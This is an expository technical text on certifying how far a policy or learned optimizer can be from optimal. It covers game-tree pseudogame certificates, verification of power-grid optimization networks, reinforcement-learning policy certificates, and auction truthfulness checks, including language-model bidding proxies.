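A checker can put an upper bound on what the best response would earn without finding that response or exploring the whole game. If the payoffs in an unexplored part of the game have a known upper limit, the checker can assume that any response entering that part earns the full limit. The resulting bound may be higher than the best response's actual payoff, but never lower.

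Suppose a policy chooses a move worth 3, and the only alternative leads into an unexplored branch. If the rules guarantee that nothing in the branch is worth more than 2, the policy's gap is zero. If the branch could be worth as much as 4, the checker can certify only that the gap is at most 1. Exploring the branch may lower that bound.

### Certificates from part of a game

Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, extended this argument to games with chance, hidden information and any number of players. They cut the game tree short at some positions and treat each cut as an ending. Real endings keep their payoffs, while each cut has a lower limit α and an upper limit β for each player that must bound every payoff beyond it. They call the shortened tree a pseudogame.

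A certificate consists of a pseudogame and a policy for each player. The checker takes each player in turn:

1. It calculates the most this player could earn by deviating while the others keep to their policies, with every cut paying β. This is the ordinary backward calculation of a best response, on a smaller tree.
2. It calculates what the player earns by keeping to the supplied policy, with every cut paying α.
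3. It subtracts the second figure from the first.

If the difference is at most ε for every player, the policies form an ε-equilibrium of the full game. To see why, take any response in the full game and ignore what it does beyond the cuts. What remains is a response in the pseudogame that reaches the same endings and cuts with the same probabilities. Its true payoff beyond each cut is at most β, so no response in the full game can earn more than the figure from step 1. By the same reasoning, the supplied policy earns at least the figure from step 2. If u\* is the true value of the best response and u is the true value of the policy, then:

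u\* − u ≤ β\* − α ≤ ε

Here β\* and α stand for the figures from steps 1 and 2. The proof holds whatever the players do beyond the cuts. The check takes time proportional to the size of the pseudogame, even if the full game is infinite.

In the earlier example, suppose the game is zero-sum and the checker explores the branch that could pay 4. The opponent moves next and can either end the game with a payoff of 1 or enter another unexplored branch, also worth up to 4. If the opponent's policy is to end the game, deviating earns 1 and the gap falls to zero. The checker need not explore the new branch, because play reaches it only if both players deviate from their policies, and equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. In general, a cut doesn't affect the certified gap if no player could reach it by deviating alone.

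### Growing the tree

For two-player zero-sum games, Zhang and Sandholm also give an algorithm that chooses the pseudogame and the policies together. Payoffs are stated for player 1, so player 2 tries to minimize them.

1. Start with a pseudogame that contains only the starting position.
2. Solve it twice, once with every cut paying its lower limit and once with every cut paying its upper limit.
3. Take player 1's policy from the low version and player 2's from the high version, so that each policy allows for the worst. The value of the high version minus the value of the low version is an upper bound on the sum of the two policies' exploitabilities.
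4. Stop if this bound is small enough.
5. Otherwise, take player 1's policy from the high version and player 2's from the low version. Open every cut that these optimistic policies reach when they play each other, and return to step 2.

If the optimistic policies reach no cut, the bound is already zero. Player 1's optimistic policy earns at least the value of the high version against any opponent, and player 2's limits any opponent to at most the value of the low version. When these two policies play each other without reaching a cut, the payoff is the same in both versions. So the high value can't exceed the low value, and the two are equal.

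In a follow-up paper, *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) point out that the algorithm reduces to familiar ones when there is no chance or hidden information. With two players it is a form of alpha-beta search, which is standard in chess programs, and with one player it is A\* search, which navigation software uses to find routes. They also replace the exact solver, which can be too slow for large pseudogames, with a method that improves the policies a little at each step while the tree grows.

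Zhang and Sandholm ran the original algorithm on several games, including Goofspiel and versions of Leduc hold'em with more card ranks, until the gap was zero. In Goofspiel, each player has the bids 1 to k, uses each once, and competes for k prizes of different values. Both players learn who won each prize but not the bids, except in an "open" version where the second player sees the first player's bid.

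| Game | Nodes in the game | Share in the certificate | Share after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Goofspiel, 6 ranks | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 2,229 | 27.5% | 13.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 ranks | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 5 ranks, prizes in random order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc hold'em, 5 ranks | 197,736 | 13.3% | 6.5% |
| Leduc hold'em, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

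Pruning removes positions that no single player could reach by deviating from the final policies. Certificates are smallest in the open game, where hidden information doesn't force the players to randomize. They are larger when the order of prizes is random, because every policy must then handle more situations.

The Leduc percentages depend on the limit used to count nodes. This version of the game allows unlimited raises, so the full tree is infinite, and the node counts include only the part with at most 12 raises in a row. With a higher limit, the same certificates would have been a smaller percentage of the tree. More importantly, the algorithm never opened a position beyond 12 consecutive raises, so it solved an infinite game with a finite calculation.

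The share of nodes falls as each kind of game grows, but the number of nodes still rises quickly. The pruned certificate for Goofspiel has 294 nodes with four ranks and 171,343 with six. In two-player no-limit hold'em, even a millionth of the tree would be far too large to store.

### Games with no small certificate

Some types of game always have small certificates. If a game has N endings, no chance and no hidden information, and the players take turns choosing from a fixed number of moves, a certificate needs only about √N nodes. One-shot games, in which each player makes a single choice without seeing the other's, also have approximate certificates of roughly that size. Zhang and Sandholm asked whether games that combine several moves with hidden information always have certificates this small, and found a simple game that does not.

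The game consists of T rounds of matching pennies. In each round both players choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. Each round is worth 1/T, so a player can score at most 1. After each round the second player learns the first player's choice, but the first player never learns the second's. With T = 20, the game has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possible endings.

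The first player must choose almost at random throughout to be nearly unexploitable, so play spreads over almost the entire tree. Cutting every branch two rounds before the end would shrink the tree to a sixteenth, but each cut would leave two rounds undecided. Those rounds are worth 0.1 in total, so the certificate could not establish a gap much smaller than 0.1. Zhang and Sandholm prove that any certificate with gap ε needs at least on the order of N^(1−O(ε)) nodes, which approaches the whole tree as ε approaches zero.

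The result applies to certificates made from part of the tree. If the first player tosses a fair coin in every round, a much shorter proof shows that it can't be exploited, because the opponent wins each round half the time whatever it does. That proof relies on the rounds being alike, which a pseudogame can't represent.

Even where small certificates exist, finding them can be hard. Zhang and Sandholm prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a certificate whose size is within a factor of c log N of the smallest, for some constant c, even with the full tree available. Their second hardness result matters more in practice, because a checker rarely needs the smallest certificate. It uses a game in which player 1 spells out a 30-bit string and is certain to win only if the string matches a secret target. The certificate is a single path of about 30 steps, but an algorithm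 without hints may have to try about a billion strings to find it.

### Certifying a policy that already exists

The measured sizes are for policies that the algorithm chose, but a checker usually receives a policy that someone else trained. It can still hold that policy fixed, set the limits in the opponent's favour, and calculate the policy's worst possible result, which is a lower bound on its value against any opponent. The checker also needs an upper bound on v\*, the value of the game. It can get one from any policy for the other seat, because a best response to that policy earns at least v\*. The tested policy's exploitability is then at most the upper bound minus the lower bound.

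A trained network is awkward to certify this way because it usually gives every action some probability. The opponent can then reach every position by its own choices, and the pruning rule removes nothing. The checker can still close rare branches without lowering the floor much. If the tested policy and chance lead to a branch with a combined probability of at most 0.001, and payoffs there have a range of 10, closing it lowers the floor by at most 0.01. But a large game has many such branches, and these reductions can add up. Zhang and Sandholm leave open how to construct the smallest pseudogame that certifies a given set of policies.

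Later work has mostly avoided that question. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a program that adapts to its opponent while keeping its own exploitability within a budget. Before playing each new policy, the program certifies it by calculating a best response over the full game tree, so the experiments use games small enough to solve.

*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) concerns methods that build a list of policies for each player instead of a tree. A checker that tests only the responses on the list can understate exploitability, as happened in rock-paper-scissors when the checker never tried paper. The paper shows that, for each player, the shortfall is exactly how much more the best response in the full game earns than the best one on the list. Computing the two players' best-response values in the full game to within ε₁ and ε₂ gives the sum of the exploitabilities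 to within ε₁ + ε₂. The checker needs those values even when the list contains every policy that some equilibrium uses, because the policies under test may combine them in the wrong proportions.

In auctions, a bidder can offer any amount, so even one decision has infinitely many alternatives. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) proves that best responses at finitely many points are enough to bound the gain from every possible bidding strategy. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) proves a bound that holds only with enough computation, and only for responses in which a small change in what the bidder observes changes the bid only slightly. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) divides a bidder's possible observations into cells, considers responses with a constant bid in each cell, and searches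 a grid of bids. It then adds an allowance for the error from each simplification.

These checks require much more computation when players act repeatedly. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025), a study of competing firms, searched for better responses by dividing each observation and action into 32 levels. The tree grew exponentially with the number of stages, which limited the analysis to four stages. The search covered only responses that those levels can express, so it estimates the best response's value but does not prove an upper bound.

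### The worst input for a learned optimizer

Some policies make only one decision but must make it well for infinitely many inputs. A grid operator, for example, repeatedly decides how much power each generator should produce to meet demand as cheaply as possible. Exact solvers can be too slow when there are thousands of scenarios to examine, so researchers train neural networks to predict the answer. A repair step then adjusts the prediction to satisfy hard constraints, such as total supply equaling total demand.

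Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, bound how far such a network's answer can be from the optimum on any permitted input. If x is the input, f(x) is the repaired answer, and c(x, y) is the cost of decision y, the worst gap is:

max over x of [ c(x, f(x)) − min over y of c(x, y) ]

One optimization problem sits inside another, because the checker must find the best decision for each x before it can evaluate that x. An earlier method by Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis replaced the inner problem with equations that hold only at its optimum. The replacement adds many variables and either-or conditions, and in general it works only if the inner problem is convex.

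Chen and colleagues instead let the outer search choose the comparison decision as well:

max over x and y of [ c(x, f(x)) − c(x, y) ]

The only condition on y is that it is a permitted decision for x. The search maximizes the difference, and a y with a lower objective value always makes the difference larger, so y is optimal for x at the maximum.

For example, suppose there are two possible inputs. On the first, the network's answer costs 10 and the alternatives cost 9 and 7. On the second, the answer costs 12 and the alternatives cost 11 and 10. The four differences are 1, 3, 1 and 2, and the largest, 3, is the worst gap. The checker does not have to work out separately that 7 is the lowest cost for the first input.

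The simplification works because the checker maximizes the gap. If it minimized the gap, a joint search would pick the worst available comparison, so the inner problem would have to stay.

Removing the nesting saves a good deal of computation. For a grid with 1,354 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), it cut the number of yes-or-no variables from 7,281 to 1,353. On one 300-bus problem, the solution time fell from 1,303 seconds to 421.

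### Closing in from both sides

A solver can handle the joint problem exactly, because each unit in the networks outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A yes-or-no variable records which case applies, and once that variable is fixed, the unit's behaviour is linear. The repair step for power grids can be written in the same way.

The solver first lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and gives an upper limit on the worst gap. It then splits the problem into parts by fixing some variables, recalculates the limit for each part, and discards any part whose limit is below the largest gap already found. If it runs out of time, the largest gap found is still a lower bound on the worst gap, and the highest limit among the remaining parts is an upper bound. The unfinished parts play the same role as closed branches in a pseudogame.

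Chen and colleagues also tried a gradient attack, which repeatedly changes the input, within the permitted range, in the direction that increases the gap. To avoid solving an optimization problem at every step, the attack estimates the lowest cost from 50,000 solved cases. In the grid problem, this estimate never exceeds the true lowest cost, so the estimated gap can be too large. A checker must therefore calculate the true lowest cost at the final input before using the result as a lower bound, and the attack, like a trained opponent, gives no upper bound.

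The table compares the two methods for networks that Chen and colleagues trained. Costs include a penalty for overloading lines. Overall demand could vary by the percentage shown, and each customer's demand by a further 5%. The solver had six hours for each problem and started from the grid's standard demand.

| Buses | Variation in overall demand | Gap found by attack | Gap found by solver | Solver's upper bound |
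|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 20% | $1,528 | $3,837 | $3,837 |
| 118 | 10% | $5,449 | $68,556 | $68,556 |
| 300 | 1% | $562,348 | $564,263 | $564,263 |
| 300 | 5% | $572,166 | $651,164 | $651,164 |
| 300 | 20% | $572,166 | $582,808 | $9.29 million |
| 1,354 | 0% | $380,674 | $360,032 | $26.0 million |
| 1,354 | 20% | $571,253 | $359,722 | $235.8 million |

Where the solver finished, its two bounds met at the worst gap, so we can measure how much of it the attack missed. The attack found 99.7% of the worst gap on the 300-bus grid with 1% variation, but only 8% on the 118-bus grid with 10% variation. The exact solver took only 14 seconds on the 118-bus problem, so there was little reason to rely on the attack there.

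On the largest grid, the attack found worse inputs than the solver did and took less than two minutes. Starting the solver from the attack's result on the 1,354-bus grid with 20% variation raised the lower bound to $578,732, though the upper bound is still about 400 times as high. The lower bound is high enough to reject the network if the operator tolerates a gap of at most $500,000. If the tolerance is $1 million, the bounds don't determine whether the network is acceptable.

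A checker can also tighten a bracket by comparing related problems. On the 300-bus grid, the solver proved that the worst gap with 5% variation was $651,164, but with 20% variation it found a gap of only $582,808. Every input in the smaller range is also in the larger one, so the worst gap with 20% variation must be at least $651,164. It is at most $9.29 million.

Chen and colleagues then applied the exact method to the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The network gives each item a score, and the repair step adds items in order of score until the next one doesn't fit. This problem isn't convex, so the earlier method can't handle it. Chen and colleagues report no gradient attack on it. Their way of estimating the best value relies on convexity, and the sorting in the repair step has no useful gradient.

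With 10 items, the solver finished in under a second. With 50 items, it took about 11 minutes when the weight limit and item values could vary by 10%, but it ran out of time at 20%. With 80 items, it took 100 minutes at 5% and ran out of time at 10%, when a 230% gap remained between its bounds. That gap measures the solver's remaining uncertainty, and the published results don't report how much value the network's choices lost. Sorting is part of the difficulty because the encoding needs a yes-or-no variable for each pairing of an item with a place in the order, or 6,400 variables for 80 items.

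*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes exact methods as typically limited to moderately sized networks that are already trained. Chen and colleagues note that faster methods for bounding a network's output don't always support the constraints needed to compare that output with an optimal decision.

### Certifying each answer separately

A network with a very large worst-case gap can still be useful if someone catches its bad answers. In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) note that these networks can have an average gap below 1% and a worst gap above 100%. They therefore certify each answer as it is produced. One network proposes a schedule for the generators, and a second proposes prices that give a lower bound on the cost of every possible schedule.

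The bound is easiest to see without transmission limits. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts. Generator A can produce up to 60 megawatts at $20 per megawatt, and generator B up to 80 at $50. The first network's schedule takes 50 megawatts from each, which costs $3,500. The second network's price is $40 per megawatt, so customers would pay $4,000. At that price, generator A could make a profit of at most $20 × 60 = $1,200, and B could make none. The cost of any schedule is what customers pay minus the generators' profits, so no schedule can cost less than $2,800. The proposed schedule is therefore within $700 of optimal.

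A price of $50 would raise the lower bound to $5,000 − $1,800 = $3,200, which is the true minimum, and would show that the gap is $300. A badly chosen price makes the bound loose but never false, so the checker doesn't have to trust the second network. The prices serve the same purpose as the function W in a value-function certificate.

If the certified gap exceeds the user's tolerance, the case goes to an ordinary solver. Klamkin and colleagues tested this on 240,000 demand scenarios for a grid with 9,241 buses. With a guaranteed gap of at most 1%, the combined system was about 925 times faster than solving every case on 24 processors, and with 2% it was over 1,100 times faster. The networks may do badly on scenarios unlike the training data, which would send more cases to the solver, but the guarantee still holds.

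This guarantee covers the combined system's answers, while Chen and colleagues' bound covers the network itself. An operator who needs every answer within milliseconds may have no time to run the solver, but would still want to know the network's worst gap. *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) also starts from paired networks that bound the optimal value from above and below. It then tightens those bounds with a statistical method, so the tighter bounds hold only with a stated level of confidence.

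### What the checker must trust

A pseudogame certificate can be trusted only if its payoff limits are correct. If the supplier claims a closed branch pays at most 2 when it can pay 4, a policy that earns 3 will pass with a certified gap of zero, and no calculation inside the pseudogame will reveal the error. The limits should therefore come from the rules of the game. In poker, for example, nobody can win more chips than the opponent has. A limit of infinity is always correct but useful only at cuts that no player can reach by deviating alone.

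The checker for a pseudogame calculates the best responses itself, so its result doesn't depend on whether the program that found the policies is correct. Chen and colleagues' upper bound depends more heavily on the solver. It holds only if the solver made no mistake in discarding parts of the problem, and the solver doesn't produce a short list of inequalities that someone else could test. Solvers also work to a numerical tolerance, so results described as "exact" don't come from exact arithmetic. For the 300-bus grid with 5% variation, runs from two different starting points gave average worst gaps of $651,163.59 and $651,163.38, a difference that is harmless here.

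The encoding must also match the network that the operator will use, including the repair step. If the developer retrains the network or stores its weights at lower precision, the old bound no longer applies. The bound also covers only the permitted inputs, so a bound for demand within 5% of normal does not apply on a day when demand is 10% above normal.

A pseudogame doesn't require encoding a network, because the checker can query the policy for its action probabilities at each position in the tree. But it requires the exact probability of every chance event in the tree, which a checker that can only play the game has to estimate from samples.

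## Certificates for environments known only from samples or a simulator

When a checker doesn't know the probabilities in an environment, it can estimate them from experience and allow for the error. It subtracts the lowest plausible value of the tested policy from the highest plausible value of the best policy. The difference is an upper bound on the suboptimality gap that holds with a stated probability.

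### Bounds from experience

Suppose a clinic has three treatments, scores each outcome from 0 to 1, and has tried each treatment 1,500 times. The average scores are 0.78, 0.77 and 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies with 95% confidence that all three are within 0.04 of the true averages. If so, the first treatment's true average is at least 0.74 and no treatment's is above 0.82, so always giving the first treatment is within 0.82 − 0.74 = 0.08 of optimal.

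If the clinic had tried the third treatment only 10 times, the margin for that treatment would be 0.49. It could be worth as much as 0.89, so the bound on the gap would rise to 0.15. If the clinic had never tried it, it could be worth 1, and the bound would be 0.26. In that case, more data on the first treatment would hardly help. Even if the clinic knew that the first treatment was worth exactly 0.78, the bound would be 0.22, because the clinic would have no data on the third.

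Dann, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Certificates*, extend this calculation to tasks with several steps. They want learning programs to publish a bound before each episode, meaning one complete run of the task, because a program that is still exploring can suddenly get worse. A doctor who sees a large bound can then take over. Their method for a task with finitely many states works as follows:

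1. For each state and action, the program records the number of tries, the average reward and the frequency of each next state.
2. Working back from the last step, it calculates an optimistic value for each action. This is the average reward plus the average optimistic value of the next state, plus a margin for error. The program caps the result at the most that the remaining steps could pay.
3. In each state, its policy takes the action with the highest optimistic value.
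4. It calculates a pessimistic value for the same policy by subtracting the margin instead of adding it.
5. It publishes the difference between the two values at the starting state, runs the episode and updates its records.

The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tries, so halving it takes four times as much data. An untried action early in a long task keeps the bound especially wide, because it might lead to the maximum reward at every later step.

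The pessimistic value needs extra care because the program chose its policy using the same data. A policy can look good partly because luck inflated the estimates used to choose it. The usual remedy is a margin wide enough to cover every policy the program might have chosen, which widens it by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of states. Dann and colleagues avoid most of this increase by comparing next states according to their optimal values, which don't depend on the data. They then correct for the difference between the policy's value and the optimal one, which is at most the gap between the program's optimistic and pessimistic values.

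### The guarantee and the experiments

With probability at least 1 − δ, every bound the program ever publishes is correct. A program could achieve that by always publishing the largest possible gap, so Dann and colleagues also prove that the bounds become small. If a task has S states, A actions and H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the number of episodes with a bound above ε is at most of the order of

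SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε

apart from logarithmic factors. For small ε, no algorithm can do substantially better.

The constants can still be large. In a task with 10 states, 40 actions and five steps, one term of the margin stays above 1 until the program has tried an action about 100,000 times in the same state (for δ = 0.05), even though the total reward is at most 5. Dann and colleagues also give a more complicated version with somewhat tighter margins, and used that version in their experiments on tasks of this basic kind.

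The researchers tested a related algorithm on a simulated task of the same size, in which the rewards also depended on ten background features, such as a patient's history. After two million episodes, they made previously rare backgrounds common. The policy's true gap and the published bound both jumped. Over the whole run, their correlation was 0.94.

In a one-step task with 40 actions, the correlation was 0.88. When the bound exceeded 0.2, the true gap also did in just over 42% of cases, so a supervisor who intervened at that threshold would often have done so unnecessarily. In a third test, with 100 actions and no background features, the bound rose whenever the program tried a doubtful action. A monitor that checked only for unfamiliar patients would have missed those actions. All these tasks were small enough for Dann and colleagues to calculate the true gap.

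### The present state of the theory

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reviews results of this kind from 2018 to 2025. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy is within ε of optimal. Steier observes that nearly all the known data requirements have the same form:

episodes needed ≈ coverage × complexity × a power of H × 1/ε² × log(1/δ)

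Coverage plays the same role as the factor C in the bound by Geist and colleagues. It requires nothing extra when the program collects its own data, but it can be the main obstacle when the program must rely on old records.

Complexity is S × A when each state needs its own estimates. The smallest number of episodes that can suffice is then about SAH³/ε². The power of H is higher than in the result by Dann and colleagues because Steier lets the probabilities differ from step to step, so there are more of them to learn. For 10 states, 40 actions, five steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives five million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. When the state is a camera image, there are far too many possible states for such a guarantee to be useful.

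Researchers can replace the number of states with a smaller quantity if they assume more about the environment. If rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in d known features, about d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough, however many states there are. But Steier warns that applying this result to features from an arbitrary neural network violates the assumption and can create misleading confidence. Guarantees for more flexible models usually need a further condition on the whole family of value functions, and developers can rarely check that condition. Finding conditions they can verify from data is still an open problem.

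Steier recommends deploying a policy only when its certificate falls below the user's tolerance. That rule is practical for small tasks, but a large neural network may have no valid certificate.

### Random opponents and chosen opponents

In the clinic example, the only error was sampling error, because the checker could list all three treatments. There may be too many opponents to list, so it may be tempting to sample them too.

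Suppose a checker draws 300 opponents at random and none of them beats the policy. If 1% of such opponents could beat it, the chance that all 300 would fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The checker can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of opponents drawn in the same way could beat the policy. This limit is useful if future opponents also arrive at random, but it doesn't cover an opponent who studies the policy and chooses the one attack in a thousand that works. Even if the checker lowered the limit to one in a million with three million draws, a deliberate attacker could still use any winning attack that remained.

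To bound exploitability, the checker can sample chance events, but it needs an argument that covers every choice the opponent could make.

In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, for example, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) estimate how much a bidder in an auction could gain by misstating what an item is worth to him. They sample the other bidders' values, because those are random, and use a grid for the bidder's own true and reported values. They then calculate the average gain for each pair of true and reported values and take the largest.

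The grid could miss a profitable lie because payoffs in auctions can jump. For example, a bidder who raises a bid from just below the highest rival bid to just above it wins the item. Balcan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, these jumps are spread out enough that a fine grid misses little. The total error then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

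Their result covers gains averaged over the other bidders' values. They don't try to estimate the largest gain across all combinations of those values, because it may come from a combination that never appears in the sample.

### A certificate for delegated play

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) studies people who act through an automated proxy, such as an advertiser whose software bids for advertising space. The user tells the proxy what he wants, and the proxy chooses an action. Dube asks how much the user could gain by lying to his own proxy. This gain is a suboptimality gap, with the honest report as the tested policy and all other reports as the alternatives. It equals what the user would earn from the best action that any report could produce, minus what he earns from the action the proxy chooses after an honest report.

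For example, suppose an item is worth 200 to the user, and a single rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. The winner pays his own bid. The best bid is 100, which wins a third of the time and earns 33.3 on average. The proxy correctly bids half of whatever value the user reports, but a separate rule then reduces any bid above 40 to 40 plus 40% of the excess. If the user reports honestly, the final bid is 64, which earns 29.0 on average. If he reports 380, the proxy bids 190, the rule reduces this to 100, and he earns 33.3, so lying gains him 4.3.

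Dube tested 25 language models as proxies in this auction, with values from 100 to 300, and found that lying produced an average gain with every model. Seventeen of the models bid identically, and for these the average gain from lying was 5.79. Dube imposed the bidding limit for the experiment, and the user could change only one number, choosing from 25 possible reports, so the results don't show how much a user might gain by rewording an ordinary request.

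Dube proposes a certificate with five items: the rules of the auction or other mechanism, a digital fingerprint of the exact proxies in use, a bound, a confidence level and the number of samples. It certifies, at that confidence level, that no user can gain more than the bound on average by lying to his proxy, whatever his true wishes are. The average is over the other users' wishes. The certificate assumes that these users report honestly and that their wishes follow the same distribution as the sample.

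### Why exact certification is intractable

Dube proves that calculating this gain exactly can be as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. Suppose one player in a game can either tell the truth, for a payoff of 0, or lie. The other players each have a private answer of yes or no. The payoff from lying is 1 if their answers satisfy a given formula, and 0 otherwise. If all combinations of answers are equally likely, the average gain from lying is the fraction that satisfy the formula. With 30 other players there are about a billion combinations, and no known method avoids exponential work for every formula.

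About 18,500 random combinations are enough to estimate the fraction to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of players. But a sample of this size can't distinguish a formula with no solution from one with a single solution in a billion. The average gain is negligible in either case, so the certificate can be correct. The stronger claim that a player never gains by lying, whatever the others answer, would be false in the second case. Dube proves that deciding whether this claim holds is also intractable in general.

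This difficulty arises when a short description stands for a huge number of possible reports or private wishes, as with text prompts. If a table lists every possibility, a program can calculate the gain, and its running time grows only moderately with the size of the table.

### Why learned estimates come out too low

The player in the formula example had only one possible lie, but a bidder in an auction of ten items, with 1,000 possible bids for each, has 10³⁰. Researchers who train neural networks to run such auctions usually look for the best lie by gradient ascent, the method Chen and colleagues used to attack power-grid networks. They start from random bids and report the largest gain from lying that they find.

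*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) repeated these searches with better starting points. It first found the most profitable lie about each item separately, then began the search from those lies and from their combination, adding random starting points for one of the networks. The table shows the average gain in auctions with three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder.

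| Learned auction | Gain found by the original search | Gain found by the new search |
|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |

The original search for RegretFormer used one starting point and found only about a seventieth of the gain that the new search did. RegretFormer also had the highest reported revenue of the three, 6.18 against about 5.5 for the others. You et al. suggest that it probably earned this by giving bidders a reason to lie that its original test didn't detect.

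For ALGnet, the main problem was that the search stopped too soon. With 300 starting points, it found a gain of 0.00014 after 100 steps, 0.00156 after the usual 300, and 0.00467 after 2,000. You et al. could show that 0.00156 was too low without knowing the true gain, because changing the bid on just one item gained 0.00217 on average, and the best lie must gain at least that much.

Each average covered 10,000 simulated auctions, so sampling error can't explain the differences. With two items, You and colleagues could try every bid on a fine grid, and their search came within 0.00001 of the grid result. With ten items, they had no exact figure for comparison, so the numbers in the right-hand column are still lower bounds.

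### Making the bound err upwards

In Dube's remedy, the checker first calculates the largest gain in each sampled case, using a method that can't understate it. It then adds a statistical margin to allow for cases outside the sample.

For the first part, Dube suggests either an exact calculation or a search from many starting points. The exact method encodes the network as a problem with yes-or-no variables, much as Chen and colleagues did for power grids. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) uses this method to prove an upper bound on a bidder's gain for a given set of values. According to *Statistically Truthful Auctions via Acceptance Rule* (2024), the exact method severely restricts the network's design and size.

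Dube describes both options as erring upwards, but only the exact calculation does. A search from many starting points can still miss the best lie. If it finds a gain of 0.005 when the true gain is 0.366, adding a margin of 0.01 for sampling error still leaves the published bound far too low. A large language model that accepts free text is too big for the exact method and has too many possible prompts to test one by one, so at present the remedy doesn't give a sound certificate for such a model.

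Where the exact method works, treating each case separately can make the bound too high. Suppose an item is worth 100 to a bidder, his proxy bids 70 after an honest report, and the only rival is equally likely to bid 20 or 60. The honest bidder always wins and earns 30. If he must choose one lie in advance, he can earn at most about 40, a gain of 10. A checker who finds the best lie in each case lets him bid just over 20 in the first and just over 60 in the second, so he earns about 60 on average, an apparent gain of 30. That bound is valid but three times too high because the bidder can respond to his rival's bid, just as the responder in rock-paper-scissors could see the other player's choice.

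### When the proxy changes

A certificate applies only to the proxies the checker tested, so Dube includes a digital fingerprint. The fingerprint covers everyone's proxies because a user's best lie depends on how the others bid. An update to a competitor's software can therefore invalidate the certificate even if the user's own proxy stays the same.

Dube shows how to avoid retesting after every small update. Let Δ be the largest change that an update makes to any proxy's action for any report, n the number of proxies, and L the most that a payoff can change per unit of change in one action. An update can increase a user's gain from lying by at most 2LnΔ. With ten proxies, L = 1 and Δ = 0.001, each update can add at most 0.02. If the checker adds an allowance of 0.1 to the original bound, the certificate remains valid through five such updates, and the checker must test again before the sixth.

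This calculation requires a finite L and a value for Δ, both of which may be hard to obtain. No finite L exists in an ordinary auction if a tiny change in a bid can decide who wins, though averaging over many possible rival bids can smooth out the jump. Δ is the largest change over every possible report, so comparing the old and new versions on a sample of prompts gives only a lower bound, and finding the maximum is again a search problem. If a provider changes a model without announcing it, the user may not know that the certificate has lapsed.

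### How a simulator's errors affect a proof

Developers often certify a policy in a simulator, where they know every probability. If they can bound the simulator's error, the checker can calculate how much of the guarantee still holds in the real environment.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are correct in the simulator, but the probabilities of the next state are slightly wrong. Let t be the largest total variation distance between the real and simulated probabilities for any state and action. This distance is the most by which the two can disagree about the probability of any event. For a fixed policy, let V be its real value, U its simulated value, and D the largest difference between them in any state. Since the rewards agree, the difference in a given state comes from the next step:

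V(s) − U(s) = γ × [real average of V − U] + γ × [real average of U − simulated average of U]

The first bracket is at most D. The second compares the averages of the same numbers under two sets of probabilities. Simulated values range from 0 to at most 1 ÷ (1 − γ), so moving a probability of t from one state to another can change the average by at most t ÷ (1 − γ). Therefore:

D ≤ γD + γt ÷ (1 − γ), which gives D ≤ γt ÷ (1 − γ)²

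With γ = 0.99 and t = 0.001, the limit is 0.99 × 0.001 ÷ 0.0001 = 9.9, on a scale where the highest possible value is 100. If the gap certified in the simulator is 1, the tested policy may be worth up to 9.9 less than its simulated value, and the best alternative up to 9.9 more. The real gap could therefore be as large as 1 + 9.9 + 9.9 = 20.8.

The effect can be this large because a small error can recur at every step. For example, two machines might each earn 1 per step until they break down permanently. The simulator gives both a 0.1% chance of breaking down at each step, so each is worth 91.0 and choosing the first appears optimal. In reality, the first breaks down with probability 0.2% per step and the second never does. Their true values are 83.5 and 100, so choosing the first has a certified gap of zero but a real gap of 16.5.

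The bound is much smaller if the environment recovers from mistakes. Suppose a repair crew soon restarts any broken machine, so the simulated values of the best and worst states differ by only 5. The second bracket is then at most 5t, and the policy's value can shift by at most γ × 5t ÷ (1 − γ), or about 0.5 instead of 9.9.

### Robust models and the cost of caution

A robust model gives a range for each uncertain probability instead of a single figure. The checker evaluates the tested policy with the least favourable probabilities in the range and the alternatives with the most favourable ones. If the real environment lies within the range, subtracting the first result from the second gives an upper bound on the gap. Dann and colleagues' certificate uses the same logic, and the data determine the width of the range.

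For the two machines, a range of 0 to 0.2% gives a lower bound of 83.5 for the first and an upper bound of 100 for the second. The robust certificate therefore gives a gap of at most 16.5, so the developer can't rely on the simulator's apparent tie.

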